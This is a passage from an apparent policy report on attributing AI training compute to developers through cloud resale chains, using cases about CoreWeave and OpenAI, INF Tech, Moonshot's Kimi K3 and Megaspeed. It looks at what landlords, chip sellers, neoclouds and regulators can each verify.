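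The kind of cut-off that Egan and Heim propose would also need legal authority. CoreWeave can suspend OpenAI's service to comply with a court injunction or a binding demand from its regulator, but it has no general right to suspend service on suspicion alone.

CoreWeave may hold much richer records than this on some customers. Its Mission Control software monitors chips, networks and storage and keeps an audit history, and another of its products schedules large training jobs. In 2025 it bought Weights & Biases, whose software tracks developers' model-training experiments. CoreWeave could hold most of the evidence a cross-check needs about a developer that uses all of these, but it may hold far less about a hyperscaler that rents bare servers.

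At the end of 2025 CoreWeave ran 43 data centres in buildings it leased or licensed. It told investors that it does "not control the operation of these third-party facilities". When OpenAI uses CoreWeave's servers through Microsoft, four companies are therefore involved: the landlord, CoreWeave, Microsoft and OpenAI. To link a reading from the building's power meter to a developer, an investigator would need CoreWeave's records of which customer had which servers, and then Microsoft's records of who used the servers assigned to it.

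The seller named in a contract can also change. CoreWeave borrows against its customer contracts, and a loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, a financial-data service, shows that CoreWeave assigned part of its March 2025 OpenAI contract to another borrower, a separate legal entity. Lenders commonly ask for this kind of arrangement, and it doesn't affect who uses the chips. But a search for sales by "CoreWeave, Inc." to OpenAI could miss that part of the contract.

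### The same operator behind Google

In June 2025 Krystal Hu of Reuters reported, in *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI*, that CoreWeave would supply capacity to Google's cloud unit, which would resell it under Google's new agreement with OpenAI. The report relied on unnamed sources. CoreWeave's announcements are consistent with it but don't confirm it. CoreWeave listed a "new hyperscaler customer" in its results for the second quarter of 2025, and the following quarter it said it had expanded its relationship with a leading hyperscaler, without naming the company in either case. The timing of the first announcement fits Google, but might also fit another large cloud company.

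If the report was right and Microsoft was still using some of its CoreWeave capacity for OpenAI, OpenAI had three routes to CoreWeave's servers by mid-2025.

| Route | Customer in CoreWeave's books | Seller whose books name OpenAI | Operator of the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Microsoft, from 2023 | Microsoft | Microsoft | CoreWeave |
| Direct contract, from March 2025 | OpenAI | CoreWeave | CoreWeave |
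| Through Google, reported in June 2025 | Google | Google | CoreWeave |

CoreWeave operates the hardware on every route, but it would list OpenAI as a customer on only one. CoreWeave's landlords would list only CoreWeave as their tenant. Although OpenAI is a very well-known customer, its name does not appear on CoreWeave's customer list when it buys through a larger cloud, and this happens without anyone needing to conceal anything.

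Reselling can make an honest developer's report look wrong. Suppose OpenAI used 100 million chip-hours on CoreWeave's servers, buying 40 million directly and the rest through Microsoft and Google. If OpenAI reported its compute by the company that ran the hardware, it would declare 100 million hours at CoreWeave, but CoreWeave would confirm only the 40 million it sold to OpenAI. If OpenAI reported by the company that billed it, both CoreWeave figures would be 40 million, and Microsoft and Google would have records of the other 60 million. Whoever cross-checks the reports needs to decide in advance which method developers should use. Reporting by biller is easier for developers, who may not know whose servers a cloud company is using for their work.

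The second method also requires figures from every company that bills the developer. Altman described CoreWeave as an addition to OpenAI's deals with Microsoft and Oracle and to Stargate, its joint venture with SoftBank. Oracle's cloud business has itself been a CoreWeave customer, according to Lockwood, so a developer could use two apparently separate suppliers whose machines are run by the same operator. A regulator that collected hours from both the operator and the clouds would have to remove the duplicates, as in the four-contract example.

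### Larger chains in 2026

CoreWeave has grown quickly since these contracts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, nearly twice its revenue for all of 2024, and its backlog was about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). The backlog was $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, when no customer accounted for more than 35% of it, so Microsoft's dominant share of revenue was already due to shrink.

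Two of CoreWeave's other contracts show further ways that the buyer of compute may not be its user. Meta, which develops its own models, committed up to $14.2 billion in September 2025. Its contract refers to data that Meta or a "Customer's End User" stores on the service. The phrase may only mean people who use Meta's products, but it could also allow for someone other than Meta using the compute. Nvidia, which makes the chips and owns shares in CoreWeave, must buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused. This obligation lasts until 2032, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). If Nvidia let other companies use that capacity, CoreWeave's books would list Nvidia as the customer.

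AI developers also rent computing to one another. In June 2026 Google agreed to pay SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, $920 million a month for computing from October 2026 to June 2029. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) called it the second such deal with an AI competitor within weeks. Google could cancel if SpaceX did not provide access to the promised Nvidia chips by the end of September. At $5 per chip-hour, the monthly fee would buy about 184 million chip-hours, more than two and a half times what the 10^26 run needed.

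Google is both a developer and a cloud company. Its name in SpaceX's customer records identifies the developer if Google trains its own models on the chips, but only a reseller if Google rents them to its cloud customers, in which case Google would have the developers' names. Google might do both, in proportions that change from month to month. SpaceX could find out how Google uses the chips only by asking, and Google may not want to tell a competitor which customers it serves or how much it is spending on training.

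### Whether disclosure would be easy

Much of the evidence suggests that chains like these are few and large, and that each company in them could simply disclose the next one. Two customers brought in more than three-quarters of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. The contracts are worth billions of dollars and are negotiated individually. Microsoft and Google know when OpenAI is their customer, and unlike a small reseller, they have the staff to track usage and report it. To connect OpenAI with the hours it used through Microsoft, CoreWeave would report the hours it sold to Microsoft, and Microsoft would report how many of those it provided to OpenAI.

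Existing disclosure falls well short of this, as CoreWeave's filings show, mainly because it serves a different purpose. The filings single out customers that supply at least 10% of revenue so that investors can judge how much losing one would hurt. A large training run can fall below that threshold, and the faster an operator grows, the larger such a run can be. A run of 70 million H100-hours would cost $350 million at $5 an hour, about 7% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. It would be less than 3% of the revenue of at least $13 billion that CoreWeave expects in 2026.

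More developers are also involved than the list of named customers suggests. CoreWeave told shareholders that nine of the ten leading model providers rely on its cloud, yet Microsoft was the only customer that accounted for at least 10% of its revenue in 2025. Even if Microsoft is one of the nine, the other eight must have bought less than that, come through another company, or arrived after the year ended. The claim doesn't distinguish a developer with its own contract from one that uses CoreWeave's servers through Azure.

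Securities filings also measure money, and most of CoreWeave's contracts are *take-or-pay*, meaning the customer owes the fee whether or not it uses the chips. A dollar figure therefore can't show how much of its capacity Microsoft left idle, used itself or passed on. Confidentiality also limits public disclosure, as the unnamed hyperscalers and the deleted passages in the OpenAI contract show, though it would matter less for a report that went only to a regulator.

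These companies could identify the developer, but no one could work out its name from what they now publish. Someone would still have to decide whether the operator or the last seller should report the name, and how often. OpenAI's case suggests that annual reporting would be too infrequent. Microsoft's exclusive arrangement was only just ending in January 2025. By June, OpenAI had a direct contract with CoreWeave and reportedly had a way to get capacity through Google, so a customer list from January would have been badly out of date.

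## INF Tech and Moonshot: two developers renting through companies abroad

OpenAI used CoreWeave's servers through companies that publish accounts in the US. Chinese developers have rented Nvidia chips through firms abroad that disclose far less, and most of what outsiders know about those deals comes from disputes over US export controls. The controls bar the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China without a licence, but until the US changed its rules in November 2026, they did not stop a Chinese company from using those chips remotely in a data centre in another country.

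These two cases show that the results of an investigation depend heavily on where it starts. The Wall Street Journal followed a batch of chips to INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that used them. In the case of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, officials and reporters started from a finished model, Kimi K3, and tried to work out whose chips had trained it. They have several partial answers, some of which the companies involved dispute.

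### INF Tech: following the chips

INF Tech develops AI for finance and health. In November 2025 the Journal reported that the company had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which President Trump had said Nvidia would not sell to China. The Journal described three transactions, and PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware summarised its findings.

| Transaction | What the buyer got | What the Journal found |
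|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to Aivres | Blackwell chips | Aivres builds AI servers in Silicon Valley |
| Aivres to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | 32 racks of Nvidia GB200 servers, for about $100 million | Indosat is an Indonesian telecoms company |
| Indosat to INF Tech | Use of the chips in Jakarta | Indosat bought the racks after securing its Shanghai customer |

The hardware changed hands twice on its way to Jakarta, but only the last transaction was a rental. Indosat ran the hardware and dealt directly with INF Tech, so it could match a customer's name with the chip-hours that customer used. This makes INF Tech's position simpler than OpenAI's was when it used CoreWeave's servers through Microsoft.

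If Indosat lined up its customer before it paid for the racks, as the Journal's sources described, Aivres or Nvidia could have learned the end user's name by asking Indosat whom the racks were for. Asking at the point of sale would not work with a cloud company that buys chips first and looks for tenants later, because it does not yet know who they will be.

The Journal relied on people who knew about the deals, because server makers don't publish their sales to individual buyers and telecoms companies don't publish lists of their AI tenants. PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware repeated its account without confirming it separately. The account is still detailed enough to test fairly easily. An investigator with legal powers could ask Aivres for one invoice and Indosat for one contract, and could visit a building in Jakarta to check for the 32 racks.

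The Journal also had to establish who owned Aivres. Inspur, a Chinese company, owns a third of Aivres's parent. The US government put Inspur on a trade blacklist in 2023 over claims that it had worked on supercomputing for the Chinese military. A seller that applied the 50% test from CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI would not have treated Inspur as an affiliate.

Lawyers described INF Tech's arrangement as completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware, though some people worried that blacklisted companies could use the same route. Because the rental needed no US licence, INF Tech's name didn't have to appear in any application to the US government, which helps to explain why reporters had to trace the arrangement.

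Each of these Blackwell chips has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, INF Tech could have used the 2,300 chips in Jakarta to train a model past the European Union's reporting threshold of 10^25 operations in about 50 days. Reaching the American thresholds of 10^26 would have occupied the whole cluster for about 500 days.

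Those figures are upper limits. Linking the Jakarta hours to a particular model would require INF Tech's job logs or a statement from the company.

### What the White House alleged about Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. A model is open if anyone can download its *weights*, the values of its parameters. Kimi K3 scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, which raised the question of how a Chinese company had obtained the computing power to train it.

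On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, answered in a post on X. He accused Moonshot of *distilling* Anthropic's Fable model, meaning that it had trained K3 on Fable's outputs. He also accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia GB300 chips, another Blackwell-generation product, and of using such chips in Thailand.

News organisations paraphrased the second accusation in ways that imply different rental chains. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* says Moonshot acquired servers and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". On that reading, Moonshot may have owned the machines and rented nothing. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, says that Moonshot illegally obtained some of Nvidia's best hardware and that it also used the same kind of chip remotely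 through an unnamed party in Thailand. On that reading, somebody in Thailand had a customer record for Moonshot or for a company acting on its behalf.

Buying the chips for use in China without a licence would have broken US export rules, but renting them in Thailand would not have done so at the time. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* nevertheless describes the accusation as one of breaking export controls. Kratsios said only that the chips in Thailand had "likely" trained K3.

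Moonshot's replies focused on distillation. The company denied that K3's performance came from it, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Moonshot employee Randy Xia pointed out that Anthropic had released Fable on 1 July and that K3 had followed about two weeks later. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". Neither Moonshot, Xia nor the embassy specifically addressed the Thai chips, so their replies are neither an admission nor a specific denial that Moonshot rented there.

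If the distillation charge were true, Moonshot would have to count Fable's training compute as well as its own under Casper and colleagues' approach to teacher models. Rental records couldn't verify that total, because only Anthropic and its suppliers could confirm Fable's compute.

### What reporters found about K3's chips

Two news organisations soon supported part of the chip accusation. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Two of them said it wanted more Blackwells for future models, such as a larger K4. This is stronger evidence of the type of chip than Kratsios's post, but it doesn't identify the supplier.

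On 31 July, Anhata Rooprai of Reuters summarised a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. Reuters could not confirm the report. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's largest investors and expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud. Bloomberg's sources said the chips provided a key portion of the computing behind the Kimi models. The chips are from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. Bloomberg reported separately that Moonshot could access Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia.

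Alibaba told Reuters that the "alleged supply of H200 chips" to Moonshot was completely groundless. The H200 is one of the fastest Hopper chips. According to The Next Web, Alibaba denied the type of chip but not having an agreement. Its statement could be accurate even if it supplied Moonshot with another Hopper model.

That would make a large difference to the amount of compute. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so 20,000 of them at 40% utilisation would perform 10^26 operations in about 145 days. The H20, a slower Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of that speed, so the same number would need more than two and a half years. A regulator that knew the supplier, the customer and the number of chips would still need to know the chip model to judge whether the cluster was big enough for such a run.

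Accounts also differ on where the Alibaba chips were. Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* suggests that Alibaba supplied them from Southeast Asia, apparently Thailand. The Next Web treats the Alibaba cluster and the Blackwells in Thailand as separate sources of compute, which fits better with Bloomberg's account of two generations of chip. If Asia Tech Review is right, the unnamed party in Thailand might be Alibaba or a company supplying it. If the two sets of chips are the same machines, counting both would overstate Moonshot's compute.

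### The enforcement review of August 2026

Within days of Kratsios's post, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, was investigating whether Chinese companies like Moonshot were accessing advanced US chips. A BIS spokesperson confirmed the formal investigation, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. An administration official said talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List, the US export blacklist, were preliminary.

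On 7 August Bloomberg described a review by the bureau's enforcement arm, which may be part of the same effort. According to Stanciuc, the reviewers were listing countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China, which is ordinary enforcement work. They were also listing countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely, which was unusual because remote use was legal.

A list of countries could narrow the search for Moonshot's supplier to a few places, but someone would then have to find the data centres in each country, learn who their tenants were and ask those tenants whether they resold capacity. It was also unclear whether the bureau could police cloud computing contracts, because Congress wrote its powers around the movement of physical goods. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the bureau that authority, but the Senate had not yet passed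 it.

The administration's policy was also inconsistent. Kratsios had not coordinated his post with Commerce. Commerce had shelved a draft rule that would have restricted chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand to keep buyers there from diverting the chips. President Trump had meanwhile allowed exports of the H200 to China, so a Chinese developer that declared H200s in its training run might have obtained them lawfully.

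### Moonshot's reported deals after K3

In November 2026 reporters found signs of three more possible suppliers. The most detailed evidence came from loan documents that Bloomberg had seen. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the documents describe a deal signed in August for Moonshot to rent 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China. Nobody could lawfully sell those chips in China without a US licence, and Bloomberg couldn't confirm whether anyone had obtained one.

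The owner of the servers was Lingmeixin, a Beijing firm that distributes DJI drones, according to its own website. Lingmeixin had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, including the spirit Maotai. The documents don't show how that company got them. Nvidia said the firms involved were not its customers, and Super Micro said it did no business with them. Tracing forward from the manufacturers' sales records would therefore have missed these machines.

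A bank provided the lead instead. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to buy the servers, and offered the servers and its contract with Moonshot as security. A lender with this kind of security has reason to keep a copy of the contract and to care whether the tenant will pay. CoreWeave also borrows against its customer contracts, which creates similar paperwork, so lenders may hold evidence about end users that no provider has published.

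Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. The change alone doesn't show whether someone corrected an error or removed an accurate name. Lingmeixin could also have overstated its prospects to get the loan, or dealt with a go-between that claimed to represent Moonshot. Payments from Moonshot to the owner, or login records from the servers, would be better evidence than the revised records.

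The contract's price of 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) is also a poor guide to the amount of compute, because Bloomberg estimated that it was roughly 350% above the going US rate. That sum would buy about 13 million chip-hours at $5 each, but fewer than 3 million at four and a half times that rate. If each server holds eight chips, as B300 servers usually do, a full year of use would come to roughly 8 × 10^24 operations, still short of the European threshold.

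CNBC reported that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot wanted them mainly for inference but was also interested in capacity for training. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, noted on 6 November that US law did not restrict cloud companies from selling compute to Chinese companies at the time.

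A provider could learn little from Moonshot's stated purpose about what such a cluster could do. At the speed and utilisation used for INF Tech's racks, 8,000 Blackwell chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 145 days, the same time 20,000 H200s would take. A European neocloud that accepted an order for inference would need to monitor the work to know whether the customer later began training.

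The third deal was in Indonesia, where INF Tech's chips were. Moonshot scrapped a $150 million agreement to use Blackwell chips in a data centre there, according to two people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. That same week, Commerce announced its rule restricting remote access. On this account, the deal ended because of the rule change, which suggests that Moonshot or its supplier had relied on the earlier rules.

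The reports add up to five possible sources of compute, with very different kinds of evidence behind them.

| Possible supplier | Chips | Basis for the claim | Company's position | Could it have trained K3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed party in Thailand | GB300 | Kratsios's accusation, with partial support from unnamed people | Moonshot's replies dealt with distillation | Yes, if the accusation is right |
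| Alibaba | About 20,000 Hopper chips | Unnamed people cited by Bloomberg | Alibaba denied supplying H200s | Yes |
| Lingmeixin, in Qingyang | 32 B300 servers | Loan documents | Moonshot disputes them | No, the deal dates from August |
| European data centre | 8,000 or more GPUs | CNBC's report of talks | None reported | No, the talks came later |
| Indonesian data centre | Blackwell, worth $150 million | Two unnamed people | None reported | Probably not |

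None of the rows is based on an admission by Moonshot. The last three are evidence of how the company was looking for chips in the second half of 2026, and they shouldn't be used to fill gaps in the account of K3. They might be relevant under a rule that also counted later fine-tuning, if Moonshot used any of these chips to develop K3 further.

### Why a finished model is a poor starting point

*Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July with a detailed technical report. That is far more than the leading American companies release about their best models, yet the argument over K3's suppliers continued for months. Weights are the numbers that training produced, and they don't identify the data centre, the owner of the chips or the customer who was billed. The same file could have come from Bangkok,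 Beijing or both.

A model's weights reveal its parameter count, which helps an investigator estimate the size of the training run from parameters and tokens. Models such as Kimi complicate the calculation because they use only some of their parameters for each token. InfoQ (2025) describes a test model that Moonshot built while developing the earlier Kimi K2, with 53 billion parameters, of which 9 billion were activated. Using the total would overstate its compute almost sixfold.

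Someone who knew only K3's headline figure of 2.8 trillion parameters could badly misjudge its training compute. Training would pass 10^26 operations after about 6 trillion tokens if every parameter were active, or after about 35 trillion if the active share were the same as in the K2 test model. The active share and the token count matter as much as the model's size, and a developer can leave either out of its report.

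Developers sometimes name their hardware. InfoQ reported that Moonshot trained K2 on a cluster of Nvidia H800s with eight GPUs in each server. Knowing the chip model helps convert chip-hours into operations, but it doesn't identify the company that rented the chips to Moonshot, because thousands of companies could own H800s.

An investigator could look for missing suppliers by subtracting the compute that known suppliers confirm from the total used in training. If an independent estimate put the total at 10^26 operations and a known supplier confirmed 6 × 10^25, the remaining 4 × 10^25 would point to at least one more supplier. But published conversions from chip-hours to operations differ by more than a factor of two, so the uncertainty in the estimate could be larger than the remainder. If the total came from the developer, it could hide a supplier by leaving out that supplier's share.

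Public weights add a further difficulty, because once anyone can download K3, anyone with enough chips can run it. According to China Money Network, Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was discussing a share of the revenue from K3 services with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Finding K3 on one of their servers would be evidence that a customer wanted to use it, not that Moonshot had trained it there.

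Outsiders can also never be sure they have found all of a developer's suppliers, because only the developer knows everyone it paid. An investigator who starts from a data centre only has to count the chips, get the list of tenants and ask each one whether it resold any capacity, but one who starts from a model has to consider every data centre in the world with enough suitable chips. Confirming one supplier, such as Alibaba, doesn't rule out a second in Thailand or a third that no reporter has heard of.

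Starting from the chips also has weaknesses. Investigators have to know which data centre to look at, and the Journal needed sources to find the one in Jakarta. Chips can also pass through companies unknown to the manufacturer, as in Qingyang. Even when the hardware is found, people may disagree about who used it, as in the dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. INF Tech was unusually easy to trace because one company bought the racks for an existing customer and rented them directly to that customer.

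For K3, the most useful missing record is probably the customer list of whoever ran the chips in Thailand, since neither K3's weights nor a list of countries can identify the customer. If the customer list included Moonshot, with dates before July 2026 and the number of chips, investigators could check much of Kratsios's accusation. If it included only a reseller, they would at least know whom to ask next.

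## Megaspeed: chips located, users in dispute

INF Tech was the only reported customer for Indosat's racks in Jakarta, so finding the hardware more or less settled who was using it. It is much harder to identify the users of chips bought by Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud. Megaspeed started up in 2023 and within three years had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Thairath Online. Officials, reporters and Nvidia have found much of its hardware but have established far less about who used it and for what.

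### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed was formed when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, split off its overseas business in Singapore and renamed it, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. By October 2025 it had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, most of them through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese company also linked to INF Tech's server supplier. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of the Times investigation.

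Two months later, Bloomberg reported a much larger figure. Using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, it counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and 136,000 GPUs imported between Megaspeed's launch and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of its report. More than half of the chips were Blackwells. That is about $34,000 a chip, which is believable for a GPU and its share of a server. The two newsrooms' totals probably differ because they were able to trace different shipments. Timing is a less likely explanation, because Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia in the summer of 2025, according to a letter from Senator Cotton's office.

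If there were 68,000 Blackwells and all of them worked on one job, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 17 days, assuming the same speed and utilisation as for INF Tech's racks. Nobody has suggested that they were used this way, and they were spread over several sites. But the calculation shows roughly how much training a business with a private customer list could host.

### Where the chips were

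Investigators first had to find out whether the chips were still at the locations Megaspeed had declared. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) jointly published a short account of the inquiry on 16 November 2026, after a personal scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had put Megaspeed in the headlines. Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024, when its monitoring for diverted chips detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents also visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

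That visit was an *end-use check*, in which officials confirm in person that exported goods are where the buyer declared and are used for the declared purpose. The sales records and the check both dealt mainly with goods. The departments did not mention asking for customer contracts, invoices or login records, but the inquiry is still open, and they may have obtained them without announcing it.

The check presumably took place in Singapore, where the Times had found a near-empty office, but the servers were in other countries. US officials also got into a Malaysian data centre, where they found export-controlled chips still in their boxes, according to Cotton's letter. They could tell from this that those chips had not yet been used to train a model, but not who would rent them later.

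Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw on its own visits to the data centres, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The missing chips may have gone to China, as US officials suspect. They may also have been in storage, in buildings that Nvidia didn't visit, or with another company that had lawfully bought them. A server can also appear twice in customs records if it enters Malaysia and later moves to Indonesia. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, which is consistent with the gap, because a chip's absence from one building doesn't show where it went.

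Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that Nvidia asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to verify that their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. A customer could answer honestly without mentioning anyone using the servers remotely.

Inspections can also go out of date quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes smugglers who took GPUs out of servers after an inspection. It also reports an accusation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres to pass audits and then shipped the GPUs onward. Regular visits and serial-number checks would make both harder, but they wouldn't show whether the user of a server in Malaysia is in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou. For that, an inspector would need Megaspeed's server assignments and a list of the customers behind them.

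### Who used them

Press reports have repeatedly named Alibaba as a user of Megaspeed's chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed leased Nvidia capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites. The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, ran Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. A much weaker source, Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026), mentions billion-dollar prepayments linked to computing rentals. If those payments took place, both companies and their banks should have records of them, so investigators would not have to rely on Megaspeed's records alone.

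Even if the reports about Alibaba are right, they don't show who trained which models. Alibaba, like Google in its deal with SpaceX, is both a developer and a cloud company, so an investigator would still have to ask it whether it used the chips itself or let others use them.

The companies' statements leave most of the dispute over who used the chips unresolved. Megaspeed said it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia said Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and its services were permitted cloud activity. Alibaba said its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had never diverted restricted chips. None of these statements conflicts with the reports that Alibaba was a customer, because remote rental was still lawful at the time and Alibaba could have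 rented from Megaspeed without anyone diverting a chip.

This may also be why US officials have published so little about Megaspeed's users. Whether a sale to Megaspeed was legal depended on where the chips went and who owned the buyer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), sellers have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company is located.

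Megaspeed's ownership is also disputed. Nvidia said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, traced a web of beneficial owners with possible ties to China. Cotton's letter described the chief executive at the time, James Tan, as a Singaporean living in Shanghai. Settling these questions would not by itself identify any of Megaspeed's customers.

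### What the landlord, the seller and the neocloud each know

At least three kinds of company held information about Megaspeed's chips, and each could have answered a different question.

| Company | What its records can establish | Example in this case | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | The tenant's name, the space it rents and the power it draws | Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne Data Centers | The tenant's customers |
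| Chip seller | Chip models, serial numbers and the first delivery | Nvidia's sales records, which Commerce requested in May 2025 | Later moves and remote users |
| Neocloud | Customers, payments, dates and server assignments | Megaspeed's contracts, which it has not published | The end user, if a customer resells |

A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws around 120 kilowatts, so the landlord's figure of 18 megawatts would be enough for about 150 such racks, or 10,800 chips, if all the power reached the servers. Those chips would need about 107 days to perform 10^26 operations. DayOne could therefore have told a regulator that one tenant had enough power for a very large training run, without knowing anything about the tenant's business.

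Power also gives a rough check on the import figures. All 136,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts, roughly 11 times the size of the DayOne tenancy. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials had noticed a mismatch of this kind between Megaspeed's imports and its disclosed data-centre capacity. If a regulator added up every lease held by Megaspeed's companies and found much less than 200 megawatts, some of the chips would have to be idle or somewhere else. Enough leased power wouldn't prove that the chips were there, because a tenant can lease more than it uses.

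Megaspeed's leases may be under several names, so a landlord asked whether it had rented space to "Megaspeed" could truthfully answer no. Megaspeed's tenancy at DayOne was in the name of Speedmatrix, and other companies in the group include MSFusion and Swiftdata.

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through distributors, server makers and other partners, and individual chips become harder to trace once they are inside complete servers. Most of the purchases the Times identified in this case went through Inspur's US subsidiary, so an investigator would need that company's invoices to link Nvidia's serial numbers to Megaspeed. Matching the invoices with an inspector's list from the data centre could then show that a particular chip had arrived and stayed. That would be strong evidence against smuggling, but it would not show who, if anyone, trained a model on the chip.

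The records that would show who trained a model therefore belong to Megaspeed, the company under investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), Megaspeed says verifiable evidence doesn't support the reports about its business, and it has hired outside lawyers to look into them. The lawyers may be able to see the customer records, but Megaspeed is their client. An outsider could check anything they publish against customers' payments, the landlords' power readings and Nvidia's serial numbers. These checks would expose an impossible claim, such as more chip-hours than the power supply allowed, but might miss a false customer name attached to a plausible number of hours.

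### The blacklisting and the criminal inquiry

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Supplying them with goods covered by US export rules now requires a licence, and officials will deny applications by default. The seven include Speedmatrix, Megaspeed companies in Singapore and Thailand, and Apex, which AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) describes as having business ties to Megaspeed.

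The Federal Register notice is of little use as a cross-check. Commerce based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips, and did not have to prove that any diversion had happened. The notice identifies no chips, sites or users. It doesn't mention Apex's parent, so the link to Alibaba comes from press reports. The list of company names and aliases may be the most useful part for attribution, because a regulator can search leases and customs records for them.

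Accounts differ on why the Commerce Department halted its criminal inquiry into Megaspeed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that linked the halt to Nvidia's lawyer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes it to the Justice Department. The two departments said in a joint statement that Justice had taken the lead after the June 2025 check. That fits the second account better, though both departments had an interest in describing an orderly handover. Bot Mutiny found no report of charges against Megaspeed by 24 November.

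Singapore's investigation is also still under way, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Investigators there may be better placed than the Americans to get the customer list, because Megaspeed is a Singaporean company. Even if they get it, prosecutors might publish only the records they need to prove an export offence. A contract for a lawful rental might therefore never appear in court, even if it were the best evidence of who trained a model.

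### What landlords and lenders did

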